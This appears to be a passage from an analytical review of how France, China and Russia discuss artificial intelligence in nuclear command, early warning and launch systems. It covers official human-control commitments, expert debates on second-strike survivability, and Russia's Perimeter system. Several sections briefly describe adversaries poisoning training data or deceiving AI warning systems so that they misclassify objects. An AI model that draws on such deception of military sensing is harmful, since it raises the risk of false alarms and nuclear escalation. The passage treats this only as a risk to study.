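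French planners worry about becoming dependent on AI. In the doctrine centre's 2018 paper, they estimated that preparing data takes 70 to 80 per cent of the time needed to design a neural network, and stressed that a system can only be as good as its data. An error may also spread if one AI system passes unchecked output to another. Faster decisions could make the command process run out of control. Benjamin Hautecouverture of the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, a French think tank, adds that commanders may come to trust an algorithm too much after it has been right many times.

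The planners propose a series of fallbacks. They would protect critical AI from physical and cyber attacks and use communications that are hard to disrupt. If those measures failed, the AI should be able to work with little data over a slow connection, and then with no connection, using the partial data it held locally. As a last resort, the armed forces should keep a minimum ability to operate without AI.

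This policy calls for using AI while remaining able to operate without it. It is written for the armed forces in general, but it seems reasonable to infer that it applies to nuclear forces, because France already builds its nuclear communications with varied, hardened and duplicate links so that the President's orders get through in all circumstances. If France added AI to one of those links, the same principle would require another route that did not depend on AI, and crews would have to keep practising the older procedures.

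### Why French officials say little

Fayet attributes the official silence to the immaturity of the technology and to a conservative French debate about nuclear deterrence. Many officials feel that bringing AI into the discussion would reduce the "purity" of deterrence.

She sums up the French attitude as two opposite beliefs that both discourage discussion. Some people think AI in NC3 is so dangerous that talking about it could cause a catastrophe. Others think NC3 is so sensitive that AI will never enter it, so they see nothing to discuss. Doubts about immature technology should fade as AI improves, but the wish to protect deterrence from new questions could last much longer.

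The most direct official comment Fayet found came from Emmanuel Chiva, the head of defence procurement, at a parliamentary hearing on deterrence. When a member of parliament asked him about AI, he answered that other states already used such techniques to make early warning more precise. He said this did not undermine the foundations of French deterrence, but that France should keep watching innovation with 2050 or 2060 in mind. In her English version, he attributes these techniques to "partners and adversaries", but his word in the French transcript was *compétiteurs*, or competitors, so the remark does not show that France's allies were using AI in early warning.

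Campaigners have criticised researchers for the same reticence about nuclear uses. Initiatives pour le désarmement nucléaire, a French disarmament group, complained that a report on military AI from Ifri, the institute where Fayet works, left out nuclear deterrence.

### The French worry about other states

France's official view is that AI does not threaten the credibility of its deterrent, which is meant for retaliation and does not rely on an early-warning system. French writers worry more about how AI might affect nuclear states that feel less secure or depend on reacting quickly. Fayet told the VCDNP panel in Vienna in March 2024 that the two main concerns were launch on warning and better detection of nuclear forces.

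Launch on warning means firing in retaliation when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. In her review, Fayet describes how AI could encourage this. A state that doubts it could retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack (its second-strike capability) may invest heavily in AI to detect an attack sooner. It could then prepare to launch as soon as the system reported a nuclear attack or a massive conventional one, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

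Better detection could create the doubt. Corentin Brustlein, a former head of Ifri's Security Studies Center, expected AI to help armed forces find mobile missile launchers and possibly submarines, which had been relatively safe until then. A government that feared losing these weapons might use them sooner. Submarines carry part of France's nuclear force, so AI in a rival's surveillance system could affect French security even if France kept AI out of its own NC3.

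Brustlein was describing what AI might make possible. Fayet's review contains no evidence that any state can reliably track French missile submarines, so the argument is a better reason to watch the technology than to conclude that deterrence has already weakened.

In a 2019 paper he wrote while training at the College for Higher Military Studies, General Pierre Réal imagined a rival that boasted about the role of AI in its nuclear forces. He worried that France, unsure how much authority the machines had, might misjudge it and hold back for fear of setting off an escalation that nobody could stop. The rival could gain from this fear even if it had greatly exaggerated what its AI did.

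### French officers, scholars and officials

Réal was also more open to AI in nuclear decisions than the official documents are. He welcomed any help it could give in analysing an attack and presenting the situation to political leaders, because this would save time. He thought it could find and track enemy nuclear forces far better than existing methods. He warned that a nuclear power that refused AI even in conventional forces could weaken its deterrent, since a nuclear bomber has to get past enemy fighters and missiles just as a conventional one does. But he ruled out letting AI carry out a whole nuclear mission without human supervision.

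French researchers also accept that automated warning could give leaders more time, and that combining people with machines could make command systems safer. They do not expect France to hand responsibility for a launch to a machine. According to the VCDNP, Fayet reported in Vienna that French think tanks agreed that France should not pursue AI in its NC3. Réal's argument for using AI to analyse an attack is hard to reconcile with that position, unless the analysis stays outside the nuclear command system.

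Fayet also described a divide between these experts and the government. Officials considered the technology too new to predict how it would affect nuclear decision-making. The experts were already asking how France should protect and strengthen its nuclear forces if its adversaries adopted AI. The two groups disagree more about whether France needs to study the problem now than about whether it should automate nuclear decisions. The experts have the better argument on timing, because France cannot control when other states adopt AI and new nuclear systems take many years to build. Fayet saw interest growing, however, and mentioned a conference on using AI to improve detection and models for assessing risk.

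In late 2025 France and Britain voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in NC3, as did the United States and Russia. The resolution calls for human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those with AI, until states eliminate all nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

Both governments had already promised human control, so the vote does not show that either wants machines to make nuclear decisions. The resolution covers entire command and communications systems, which is broader than Britain's promise of political control over the weapons, and it ties its demand to nuclear disarmament. Either feature could explain an objection, but the voting record does not include reasons. The vote shows that France would not accept this text, but not which uses of AI, if any, French officials would allow in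 NC3.

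## China: official commitment to human control, expert debate on nuclear uses

The Chinese government also promises human control, but in its own policy papers on AI it applies the promise to "relevant weapon systems" without naming nuclear weapons. Chinese experts are more specific in the articles that Su and Yuan collected for the ELN. They discuss AI in early warning, nuclear command and even missile launchers, and they disagree about whether AI threatens a country's ability to retaliate.

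Most of these authors write about other countries or about nuclear states in general. Su and Yuan found that Chinese discussion of AI in nuclear command focuses on China's competitors, so a Chinese journal article that lists possible uses is not describing China's plans.

### AI as a pillar of military modernisation

Su and Yuan treat 2017 as the turning point. In March, Premier Li Keqiang included AI in the government's annual work report for the first time. In July, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In October, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that China should speed up development of an "intelligent military".

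Official documents describe military modernisation as a combination of mechanisation, informatisation (connecting forces through information networks) and "intelligentisation" (adding AI and automation). The defence ministry wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to pursue all three together as part of its goals for 2027, the PLA's centenary. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed science and technology at the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, predicted that AI would lead to a "profound military revolution". He used the Chinese phrase "overtaking on a curve", which means using a change in technology to pass a stronger rival.

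For defence, the 2017 plan concentrates on command and decision-making, war-gaming and equipment. China develops these through "military-civil fusion", a policy under which civilian and military organisations share research and facilities. According to Saalman's (2026) SIPRI survey, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, the plan's only nuclear passage concerns security at nuclear power plants.

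### The position papers of 2021 and 2022

China submitted its first position paper on military AI in December 2021, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Xinhua (2021), the state news agency, reported that Ambassador Li Song called it China's first proposal for regulating military AI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) states that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control", that people should be able to suspend them at any time, and that humans should bear final responsibility. China also asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to avoid the premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences.

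The paper does not mention nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence that the government wanted to exempt them, because the treaty covers conventional weapons. Still, the wording fits nuclear command poorly. Unlike a drone, a ballistic missile cannot be recalled, so the rule about suspension would have to apply before launch. Software that classifies radar tracks is not a weapon system in the ordinary sense, so the Chinese promise, like the British one, leaves open how far AI may shape the information leaders receive.

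Li Song submitted the second paper in November 2022 to another meeting under the same treaty, according to China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022). The paper covers AI ethics in general and recommends ethical guidelines and self-regulation. Su and Yuan found that both papers emphasize human control of weapon systems.

Neither paper defines how much control is enough. In a July 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons, China wrote that acceptable systems could have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as they always remained under human control. Su and Yuan pointed out that China had not defined "responsible" development of military AI either. They thought China was unlikely to propose limits on it because the country was adding AI to its own forces so quickly.

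The government also used the papers to object to restrictions on technology trade. In 2021 it warned against "overstretching the notion of national security", and in 2022 it opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' technological progress. Su and Yuan read this as a sign of growing concern that the United States and its allies would cut China off from advanced technology.

### Intelligence, command and autonomous launchers

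The clearest list of nuclear uses in the review comes from Wu, Shi and Xia, who wrote in a Chinese missile journal in 2020. They described three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons:

- Intelligence analysis and decision support: AI could compare intelligence from different sources to identify a nuclear attack faster and more accurately, and predict where an enemy might deploy its weapons.
- Command and control: AI could improve the nuclear command and control system itself.
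- Launchers: engineers could build launchers with more autonomy and so strengthen the "autonomous strike capability" of nuclear weapons.

In a 2022 article, Han Hongtao described in more detail how AI could support intelligence, command and communications. Uncrewed systems could carry out reconnaissance, and machine learning could process the large amounts of data they collect. AI could also help commanders forecast how an opponent would produce, deploy or use nuclear weapons. It could defend communications against cyber-attack and jamming, and run networks that repair themselves after damage.

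Autonomous launchers are the most surprising item, because Su and Yuan also report an informal consensus among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should stay "auxiliary" in strategic command. These groups generally want humans to make the final decision, however far the technology advances.

Wu, Shi and Xia do not directly contradict this consensus, because they discuss what engineers could build, while the consensus concerns what states should allow. They judged autonomous launchers technically achievable and listed reliability, legal and moral opinion, and the military's lack of trust in such systems as obstacles. A more autonomous launcher might also only drive itself to a hiding place and prepare its missile while waiting for a human order. But "autonomous strike capability" suggests more than driving, and in the passages Su and Yuan quote, the three do not explain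 what part a human order would play.

Su and Yuan also give little evidence that there is a consensus. They cite only a 2019 article in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper. They cite the same article for a quotation from the 2021 position paper, which was published two years later, so the reference may be a mistake.

Other articles in the review agree that humans should decide. In 2022, Long and Xu called for nuclear states to agree on strict human control of launch decisions. They also proposed banning AI from nuclear command and control systems, rather than just keeping it auxiliary, and keeping nuclear weapons off AI-enabled uncrewed vehicles. Their ban would rule out much of what Wu, Shi and Xia describe, including improvements to the command system. The experts therefore agree far more about who should make launch decisions than about how much AI should help prepare them.

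A system can also count as "auxiliary" when software does the planning, because a person still chooses the plan. Wang Yuanhang's 2022 study of American command systems describes a project in which software predicts the enemy's next moves and produces several plans. The commander then chooses the best one without having to care about the details of each.

Su and Yuan also report a consensus that nothing clearly indicates that nuclear-armed states intend to apply AI to their nuclear weapons. This is hard to reconcile with passages they quote. Chen Xi, Ge and Song wrote in 2021 that many countries had already partly automated early warning, command and missile targeting. Another passage describes nuclear powers' command systems as increasingly reliant on rule-based expert systems and deep learning. The claims are consistent only if "nuclear weapons" means the missiles and warheads, not the warning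 and command systems around them.

### The dispute over second-strike capability

Chinese experts disagree most about whether AI makes nuclear forces easier to destroy. China's arsenal is relatively small, though growing fast, so keeping a second-strike capability is the country's central strategic concern.

Mobile launchers survive mainly by hiding. Chen Xi, Ge and Song argued that AI could help technologically advanced states detect, identify, track and destroy mobile or concealed launchers. Such a state might hope to eliminate an opponent's nuclear force in a single strike. Zhang Dongdong made a similar argument in 2022 and added that conventional weapons could carry out much of the strike. Each nuclear power has so far accepted that the other can destroy it, but Zhang feared that AI would leave only one side vulnerable. Some states would seek this advantage even if they never meant to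 strike first, because it would help them bargain.

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing thought AI could do harm just by weakening the belief that retaliation is certain. Like the British and French writers, they feared that leaders who doubted they could retaliate would feel pressure to fire first. They added that such leaders might build more dangerous weapons to compensate. The resulting arms race could push states into deploying unsafe AI.

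Jia Zifang and Wang Dong took the opposite view in 2020. They accepted that AI could in theory improve the search for nuclear weapons but thought this would be much harder in practice. They argued that even better surveillance would not fundamentally change how many weapons survive a first strike, and that AI would do little to stop those weapons from penetrating missile defences. Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting reached a similar conclusion in 2022. They noted that data for finding nuclear weapons is limited, and they expected surviving missiles to inflict unacceptable losses, so that no major power would have a reason to strike first.

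Alex Richter's 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research organisation, gives some physical reasons for this confidence. Drones with conventional explosives cannot easily destroy hardened silos and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. Launchers can be hidden in mountain caves. At sea, an attacker would need a very large number of underwater drones to find and follow submarines across whole oceans.

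The two sides are partly answering different questions. Jia and Wang discuss whether weapons would physically survive, while Chen Qi and Zhu discuss whether leaders would believe that they would. A state's launchers may be as hard to find as before even if its leaders become less sure of that. The sceptics also limit their claim to the short term or the foreseeable future, so Zhang could still be right later.

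The sceptics' case is weaker for China than for the United States or Russia, although Jia and Wang group the three countries together. If an attacker found the same share of each country's launchers, China would have the fewest left. The difference is clearest at sea, where the United States has 14 ballistic missile submarines and China has six, according to Richter. He also cites a researcher in Beijing who is concerned that China's submarines perform worse than those of other nuclear powers. Cheap underwater drones might be able to wait at the narrow passages that submarines must use instead of searching a whole ocean. Some Chinese analysts present this as an opportunity for China to track other countries' submarines.

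In the passages Su and Yuan quote, neither side estimates how many launchers a given system would find or how many would survive. Both rely instead on general claims about geography and technology.

Su and Yuan quote Zhang and the two Tsinghua scholars for their warnings, but Saalman also found stabilising uses of AI in their work, so the experts are less divided than the quotations suggest. Chen Qi and Zhu thought that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when states do not trust each other. They also argued that a threatened country could harden its silos, attack the enemy's sensors or deceive the enemy's algorithms. Zhang expected AI to make early warning more reliable and to help check compliance with arms control agreements. However, surveillance software that reassures a state about an opponent's intentions may also help it locate the opponent's missiles.

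### Errors, false data and the shortage of examples

Wu, Shi and Xia worried most that AI cannot explain its decisions. Nuclear security depends on reliability and trust, they wrote, and people are unlikely to believe an instruction if the system cannot show the reasons for it. Chen Xi, Ge and Song feared nearly the reverse, that people would find it hard to intervene when an automated warning system raised a false alarm. Both problems could occur in the same warning centre, where officers might ignore a correct warning because they could not check it, or fail to stop a false one because the system had already passed it on.

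Several authors discuss how an enemy could deliberately deceive an AI system by disguising its mobile launchers or contaminating the training data so that the system learns to misclassify objects. The review adds that people often struggle to verify an AI system's warnings in the real world. Cai and Dai thought that altered signals could lead a state to misjudge an opponent, and Richter describes Chinese concern about faked video or audio of leaders reaching another country's intelligence service during a crisis. Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology warned that AI-enabled cyber-attacks could paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that leaders would feel pressed to use their weapons before they knew who was responsible.

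Chinese experts, like American and British ones, disagree about whether AI gives leaders more time. Cai and Dai warned that AI surveillance could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and raise the risk of accidental escalation. Richter reports that other experts expect AI to screen warning data quickly and separate false alarms from real ones, which would give leaders longer to respond. In their summary of the military literature, Su and Yuan list shorter decision times as a benefit. Faster decisions are a clear benefit in air defence, where they can save the target, but less obviously so in nuclear command.

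The lack of training data makes all these risks harder to reduce. In a 2022 article on military command in general, Zhao Wei, Ye Jun and Wang Bin explained that developers of systems for assessing a situation, assigning targets and advising commanders have few examples, and that those examples lack labels showing which judgement was correct. A developer can label a picture as showing a missile launcher or a truck, but often nobody can say for certain which decision would have been best in a battle. The models for assessing threats have also not been tested in real combat.

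Wang Fengchun was more hopeful, writing in 2021 that an intelligent command system could help extract knowledge from a few events, or even a single one. But Zhao and colleagues judged the methods for learning from small samples too immature to support command decisions. They proposed using civilian resources and online war games to produce large amounts of training data.

Saltini's objection to synthetic examples also applies to war games, because players know that no real missile is coming. A model trained on their choices would learn how people act in a simulated crisis, which may differ from how leaders would act in a real one.

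Su and Yuan see China's dependence on American technology as another bottleneck. They expected US limits on semiconductor exports to slow Chinese military AI in the short term, but thought China could eventually overcome the problem.

### Where officials and experts agree

Su and Yuan conclude that officials and experts both see military AI as unavoidable and as the key to winning future wars. Both groups also expect it to make decisions more complex, want humans to stay central, and accept a need for arms control.

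Chinese experts and officials differ mostly in how precise they are. Officials have kept to general principles, while experts name nuclear command, launch platforms and even particular bans. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, for example, suggested in 2021 that China seek agreements not to attack nuclear facilities with autonomous weapons and not to test autonomous weapons of mass destruction. One article in the review criticizes the "considerable ambiguity" in China's position on autonomous weapons, because the government had not made clear whether it wanted to prohibit them or regulate their use.

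Distrust of the United States explains part of this caution. Wang Meili and Du Chenjie argued in 2021 that Washington joined talks on autonomous weapons to gain time to build a decisive lead. Su and Yuan add that China has little experience of arms control, and that the dominant view there is still that arms control could limit the growth of China's power.

They also think that politics matters more than technology in Chinese assessments of the risk. The Communist Party insists on complete control of the armed forces, so it is unlikely to let a machine order a launch. Su and Yuan present a recent change of leadership in the missile force as a sign of this insistence on control. According to a study that Saalman cites, nuclear orders would probably go from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint command for the campaign.

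### Official papers and expert writing in 2025 and 2026

China again left nuclear weapons out of its own paper on military AI in April 2025, even though the November 2024 statement by Xi and Biden had named them. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, a submission to the UN by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, promoted a "people-centered approach" to military AI. It proposed testing systems according to their level of risk and repeated that relevant weapon systems must be under human control.

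The government addressed the subject again in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) describes the white paper as the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear weapons policy in about 20 years. In the passage on AI, which Saalman quotes, the government says humans should take "ultimate responsibility" and control all relevant weapon systems to prevent unauthorised actions. The official English version also introduces the term "human primacy".

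Saalman sees this as a return to broader wording after the nuclear wording of 2024, and as a sign that China's position may change. But the government had already used the broader wording in its April submission, so it seems more likely that China never replaced it. The white paper does not withdraw the joint statement, but China has twice had the chance to make the nuclear commitment in its own name and has not done so.

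Elsewhere in the white paper, the government says it is building early warning, command and control, missile penetration and rapid response capabilities for its nuclear forces, the same four priorities as in its 2015 defence paper. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also criticises "Golden Dome", the American plan for a global missile defence system, as a threat to strategic stability. This criticism is related to the experts' concern about retaliation, because missile defence would have fewer missiles to stop if AI had already helped an attacker find most of the launchers.

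In a 2025 article cited in Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026), Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao argued that American AI could find China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea while also improving missile defence. According to Richter, analysts writing in Shanghai that year expected China to respond by making its nuclear forces more mobile and better at penetrating defences.

Others focused on failures within the command system. Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies argued in April 2025 that AI in NC3 would increase the risk of nuclear escalation. Lu Chuanying wrote the same year that leaders might doubt the decisions of opaque systems in an emergency, the problem Wu, Shi and Xia had described five years earlier.

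Yuan concludes that Chinese analysts still trust AI relatively little and still want human intervention in NC3. The brief is a useful update but weak evidence that opinion has stayed the same since 2023, because Yuan repeats several of the earlier review's findings in almost the same words and relies on many of the same articles from 2018 to 2022. The footnote to the claim that American military AI would undermine stability in a crisis contains only the words "Chinese sources here".

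Yuan calls China's official position on military AI "ambivalent". Beijing proposes international rules but has declined to join declarations from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. One of these, the 2024 *Blueprint for Action*, emphasises human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China accepted a similar principle with Biden two months later, so it probably did not object to human control itself. Yuan cites analysts who think Beijing wants to keep as much freedom as possible in its competition with the United States.

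Public information about AI in Chinese NC3 remains scarce. Saalman draws on secondary sources to list AI-related functions in the guidance of the DF-26 missile, in radars and early-warning platforms, and in the H-6N bomber. These sources link AI to China's nuclear forces more directly than the official papers do. But most of the listed functions are in weapons and sensors, and officers may still use other means to check the results from a radar that sorts its signals with AI.

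## Russia: support for automation, little official detail

Russian officials have published even less about AI in nuclear command than Chinese officials have, but Russian officers and engineers describe in some detail software that guards mobile missiles, predicts when parts will fail and processes radar signals. In Saltini's table of AI uses, Russia is the one state of the five listed with only expert sources.

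Most of the Russian entries come from Oleg Shakirov's country review. He is a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University who previously worked at Moscow think tanks and the Russian Diplomatic Academy, according to the European Leadership Network. Some of the experts he quotes are close to the state. Vasily Burenok, who called AI one of the main directions of scientific and technological progress, headed the 46th Central Research Institute, a leading centre for military AI. Such experts do not set policy, but they know more about the armed forces' plans than readers might expect.

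### Official policy on military AI

President Vladimir Putin said in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) traces how AI then moved from economic policy into defence. Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and updated it in 2024. In 2020 Putin called AI a military priority for countering American and NATO advantages. In 2021 the government made AI a priority of the 2027–2033 state arms programme, and in 2022 the Ministry of Defence adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces.

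Shakirov told the Vienna panel in March 2024 that Russia had no formal document on the military use of AI, according to the VCDNP. This seems to contradict Puranen and Kukkola, who cite Shakirov's work for the 2022 concept. The most likely explanation is that he meant a public document. Online study notes on the European Leadership Network review describe the concept as non-public and give a title that refers to weapons systems using AI. It is unclear from the title whether the concept also covers warning and command.

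The same notes report that General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, proposed in 2021 that arms control talks should cover AI, outer space and cyberspace. Russian leaders have discussed military AI fairly often, but they have said much less about its role in the nuclear forces.

### Engineers and diplomats

The military and international relations authors in Shakirov's review seldom overlap. The military authors concentrate on military and technical matters, while the international relations authors see the same problems "through diplomatic and political lenses", as the European Leadership Network puts it. For example, a missile officer might ask whether new software can get an order through enemy jamming, while an international relations scholar would ask whether it makes either side more likely to fire first.

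Karasev (2020), a researcher at the Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Moscow, belongs to the second group. He starts from the crisis in nuclear arms control and notes that many experts want to treat new information technologies, including AI, as a factor in strategic stability. Stefanovich, a research fellow at the same institute, is unusual in doing both, citing technical papers on the missile forces and then considering how other countries might respond.

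Shakirov thought that the lack of shared terminology made the subject harder to discuss even inside Russia. The official encyclopedia of the Strategic Missile Forces, which operate Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles, defines military AI as research into systems that imitate human perception and reasoning. The definition covers both neural networks and expert systems, which apply knowledge supplied by people. When a Russian author writes that the nuclear forces already use AI, that software may therefore be rule-based.

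### Guarding and maintaining the missile forces

Saltini lists several current Russian uses: video surveillance, protection of fixed and mobile objects, security along patrol routes, and decision support for daily activities and combat management. The notes to the European Leadership Network study attribute a very similar list to two Russian authors, Matvienko and Uvarov, who in 2021 sorted possible uses of AI in the missile forces into eight classes of task. These classes do not necessarily describe systems in service, so some of the uses Saltini lists may not be current.

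The most concrete examples of automation involve guarding missile sites. According to the notes, General Sergey Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, has described automated security systems that use radar and optical sensors to detect saboteurs. The missile division at Kozelsk has remote-controlled guns. Another system, Dym-2, protects launch sites for Yars and Avangard missiles and can work under human control or autonomously. Russian developers are also trying to teach neural networks to tell friend from foe. A machine might therefore have some autonomy to shoot at people near a nuclear missile, even though it has no authority over the missile itself.

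Maintenance is a less dangerous use. In 2018 three Russian researchers described a neural network that predicts how much longer the parts of a missile system will last. The model determines which diagnostic readings matter most and weights them accordingly. Stefanovich reports that a full-scale experiment confirmed that the model worked, but the experiment used civilian air-conditioning equipment. He expected such tools to be useful because the missile forces still have a lot of old equipment and have repeatedly extended its service life. The experiment shows that the method can predict wear in a machine with plenty of operating data, but missiles sit idle most of the time, so engineers would have fewer failures to learn from.

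Researchers proposed an automated logistics system for mobile missile units in 2015. They estimated that it would improve control, make communications more stable under electronic attack and reduce the amount of information units had to send. According to the European Leadership Network notes, they calculated that the system would cut information-processing time by a factor of 2.8 and decision time by a factor of 1.3, and make an order twice as likely to get through in nuclear or electronic warfare. These figures come from a mathematical model, not a field trial. The proposal also shows how hard it is to separate "auxiliary" software from nuclear command, since a supply system that improves the delivery of orders has become part of NC3.

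### Radar, retaliation and launch orders

Russian experts see radar processing as one of the most useful applications of AI, and Saltini reports that the risks of malfunction there are comparatively small. Andrey Zhuravlev, a lieutenant colonel cited in the study's notes, argues that people cannot effectively process the volume of imagery that modern radars produce, but that neural networks could do it fast enough to give a reliable picture of the airspace. Other authors want AI for target recognition, which older algorithms do badly.

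The risk is small only if people can check the result another way. A network that mistakes a flock of birds for an aircraft causes little trouble in peacetime, but an early-warning radar can start the process that leads to a launch decision. If the radar's software has already discarded the doubtful signals, the officers who check the warning may have nothing to compare it with.

Russian officials say that people make the final decisions about missile warnings. In March 2022, Russian warning equipment automatically detected a North Korean missile launch. Sergey Suchkov, who headed the main missile-warning centre, said that personnel still made the final decision on whether the launch was real, after analysing the missile's flight. Yury Anoshko, who heads the company Radio Technical and Information Systems, accepts AI for calculations and for diagnosing faults in radar stations. But according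 to the European Leadership Network, he insists that people make the decisions based on warning data, because a software error could have irreversible consequences, and he cites the film *Terminator* as a warning.

After the warning, AI software described by Stefanovich would estimate the attack's scale, source and possible purpose, and predict the damage. It could then help commanders move forces out of the enemy's reach and work out the best use of the remaining weapons, updating the plan as new data arrived. Estimating purpose is the weakest part of this proposal, because sensors can measure where a missile is going but the software would have to guess why an enemy fired it.

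Stefanovich distinguishes these tools from AI on board a weapon. An onboard system might guide the Avangard, a hypersonic glider that is very hard to steer from the ground, or the Poseidon, an underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead. This software acts after the launch decision, so a human role in that decision gives no control over later guidance errors.

Saltini's table lists "semi-automatic launch order transmission" as a possible Russian use of AI. She cites the Center for Naval Analyses rather than Shakirov. This American assessment is weaker evidence of Russian interest than a Russian officer's proposal would be.

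### The case for AI throughout the command structure

Saltini reports that some Russian analysts want to put AI into the whole command structure instead of using it for separate tasks, although her footnote cites Fayet's review of French writing, apparently by mistake. Part of the reasoning in Shakirov's extracts is that commanders need to make better decisions with their automated systems as war becomes faster, but the data they need is huge, varied and often contradictory. Writers from the missile forces and the Combined Arms Academy expect future wars to become contests between whole systems of intelligence, command and strike.

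If they are right, improving one part of the system achieves little. A radar that identifies a target in seconds saves no time if the next headquarters has to re-enter the data by hand. But connecting the parts could let errors spread between them, as French planners feared.

Russia has been trying to build such a system for its armed forces since the early 2000s. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, which covers developments in 2025, describes a plan to link sensors, commanders and weapons in one digital environment, from tactical units up to the strategic leadership. The Ministry of Defence wrote standards for this environment and in 2013 adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, in place of Microsoft Windows.

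Progress has been poor, mostly for organisational reasons. The ministry relies on state research institutes that are good at building missiles but lack the people and methods for modern software. Developers collect requirements partly through paper questionnaires, and several organisations own the data without clear responsibility for it. An earlier tactical command system went into production in 2018 but suffered from unreliable links and jamming. In August 2025 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced another system, Svod, with field trials to start that autumn.

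The war in Ukraine has shifted effort towards smaller programs that solve immediate problems. One of them, Glaz/Groza, turns drone video into targeting data and has cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to minutes. CSIS reports that the Russian military rates its AI for images, sensor data and signals at six to nine on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, but its software for analysing text at only one to three. This less mature software limits document processing and decision support for higher commanders.

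These ratings are based mainly on conventional war, but they suggest where Russia's nuclear forces are likely to use AI first. Guard cameras and radar processing can use the more mature technology, while advice to leaders would depend more on the weaker technology. Russian developers are trying to catch up there by adapting foreign models that anyone can download, such as Llama and Qwen. They also have large amounts of drone footage for training, but no comparable data on nuclear war.

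Russia has failed to connect its conventional forces, but its nuclear command may be less fragmented because nuclear forces have fewer units and a more limited set of orders. DefenceTalk reported that Karakayev told a newspaper the missile forces were introducing a fourth generation of automated control systems with three redundant communication links. These links would make an order more likely to arrive, but he did not describe them as AI.

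### Fears about crisis stability

Russian writers on arms control are more worried about AI than the engineers are. Shakirov found that participants in the debate on strategic stability tend to see AI as destabilising. They fear that an error in an AI system, or an attack on one, could start a nuclear war, and that an enemy could use AI-enabled drones to attack nuclear forces or their command posts without using nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network notes also mention Russian concern about swarms of American cruise missiles that fly very low and regroup on the way to their targets.

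According to Stefanovich, such an attack would threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, which is what the Russian Foreign Ministry means by strategic stability. By that definition, Russian AI that helps missiles survive or penetrate defences is stabilising. Stefanovich accepts this but adds that other states may see these improvements as a threat and copy them. He wants regular talks about nuclear modernisation so that rivals do not misjudge what Russia has built.

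According to the study notes, Protasov and colleagues, researchers at the Ministry of Defence, thought AI might produce a universal form of deterrence in which nobody could gain by attacking. They also thought it might give one side an illusion of assured superiority, which could raise the risk of unintended escalation. The second outcome seems more likely in the near term, because a government can overestimate an untested system long before every state has a reliable one.

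Saltini reports that a few experts are cautious even about limited uses. Their caution is reasonable, because a state under attack may not be able to tell whether the attack hit a maintenance network or a command network.

### People in the nuclear decision

Both groups of authors agree that people should remain central to decisions on nuclear use. In the European Leadership Network notes, Igor Fazletdinov, a military scholar, says no level of AI should exclude people from control of nuclear systems. Karakayev calls the system that delivers combat orders automated but not automatic, meaning it needs a person to act. He also rejects the idea that AI will replace the crews on duty. This is the most direct statement by a serving Russian commander in the review's material.

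CSIS found the same position in Russian military writing on command in general, which holds that AI should process sensor data, forecast events and recommend actions, while commanders keep authority and responsibility.

Stefanovich doubts that this is enough. He writes that people will remain involved in assessing the situation, making decisions and using weapons, but that officers may come to form their views "solely on the basis of a machine's conclusions". He finds this more threatening than a system that openly replaces the officers. His point also applies to Suchkov's example, because the officers' independence depended on how much software had changed the flight measurements they analysed.

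The agreement may also be conditional. Stefanovich considers fully automated nuclear retaliation technically feasible and thinks governments might again consider giving machines the authority to retaliate in advance if strategic stability deteriorated quickly. Russia already has a system that comes close to full automation.

### Perimeter

In normal conditions, Russia's highest political and military leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, described the steps in a newspaper article. An officer at the missile-warning centre decides whether an alert is a malfunction or an attack, then informs a general at the General Staff's command post. The general alerts the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who can confer and send an order through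 portable terminals known as Cheget.

Perimeter is meant to pass on a launch order if this chain fails. According to Timoshenko, the Soviet Union tested it between 1979 and 1982 for use after an attack had killed the leaders or destroyed their communications. It is often called "Dead Hand" in the West, though Timoshenko uses that name for only one component.

Russian accounts agree most on how the launch order would be transmitted. Command missiles carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. Some stood in protected silos, and a mobile version was carried on vehicles. After launch, they would fly high above Russia and broadcast launch commands to the surviving nuclear missiles. General Viktor Yesin, chief of staff of the missile forces from 1994 to 1996, said in November 2018 that Perimeter was working and had even been improved. He added that it could launch only the missiles that survived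 the enemy's first strike. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a blog post that translates the news report of his interview, notes that he did not explain how anyone would activate the system.

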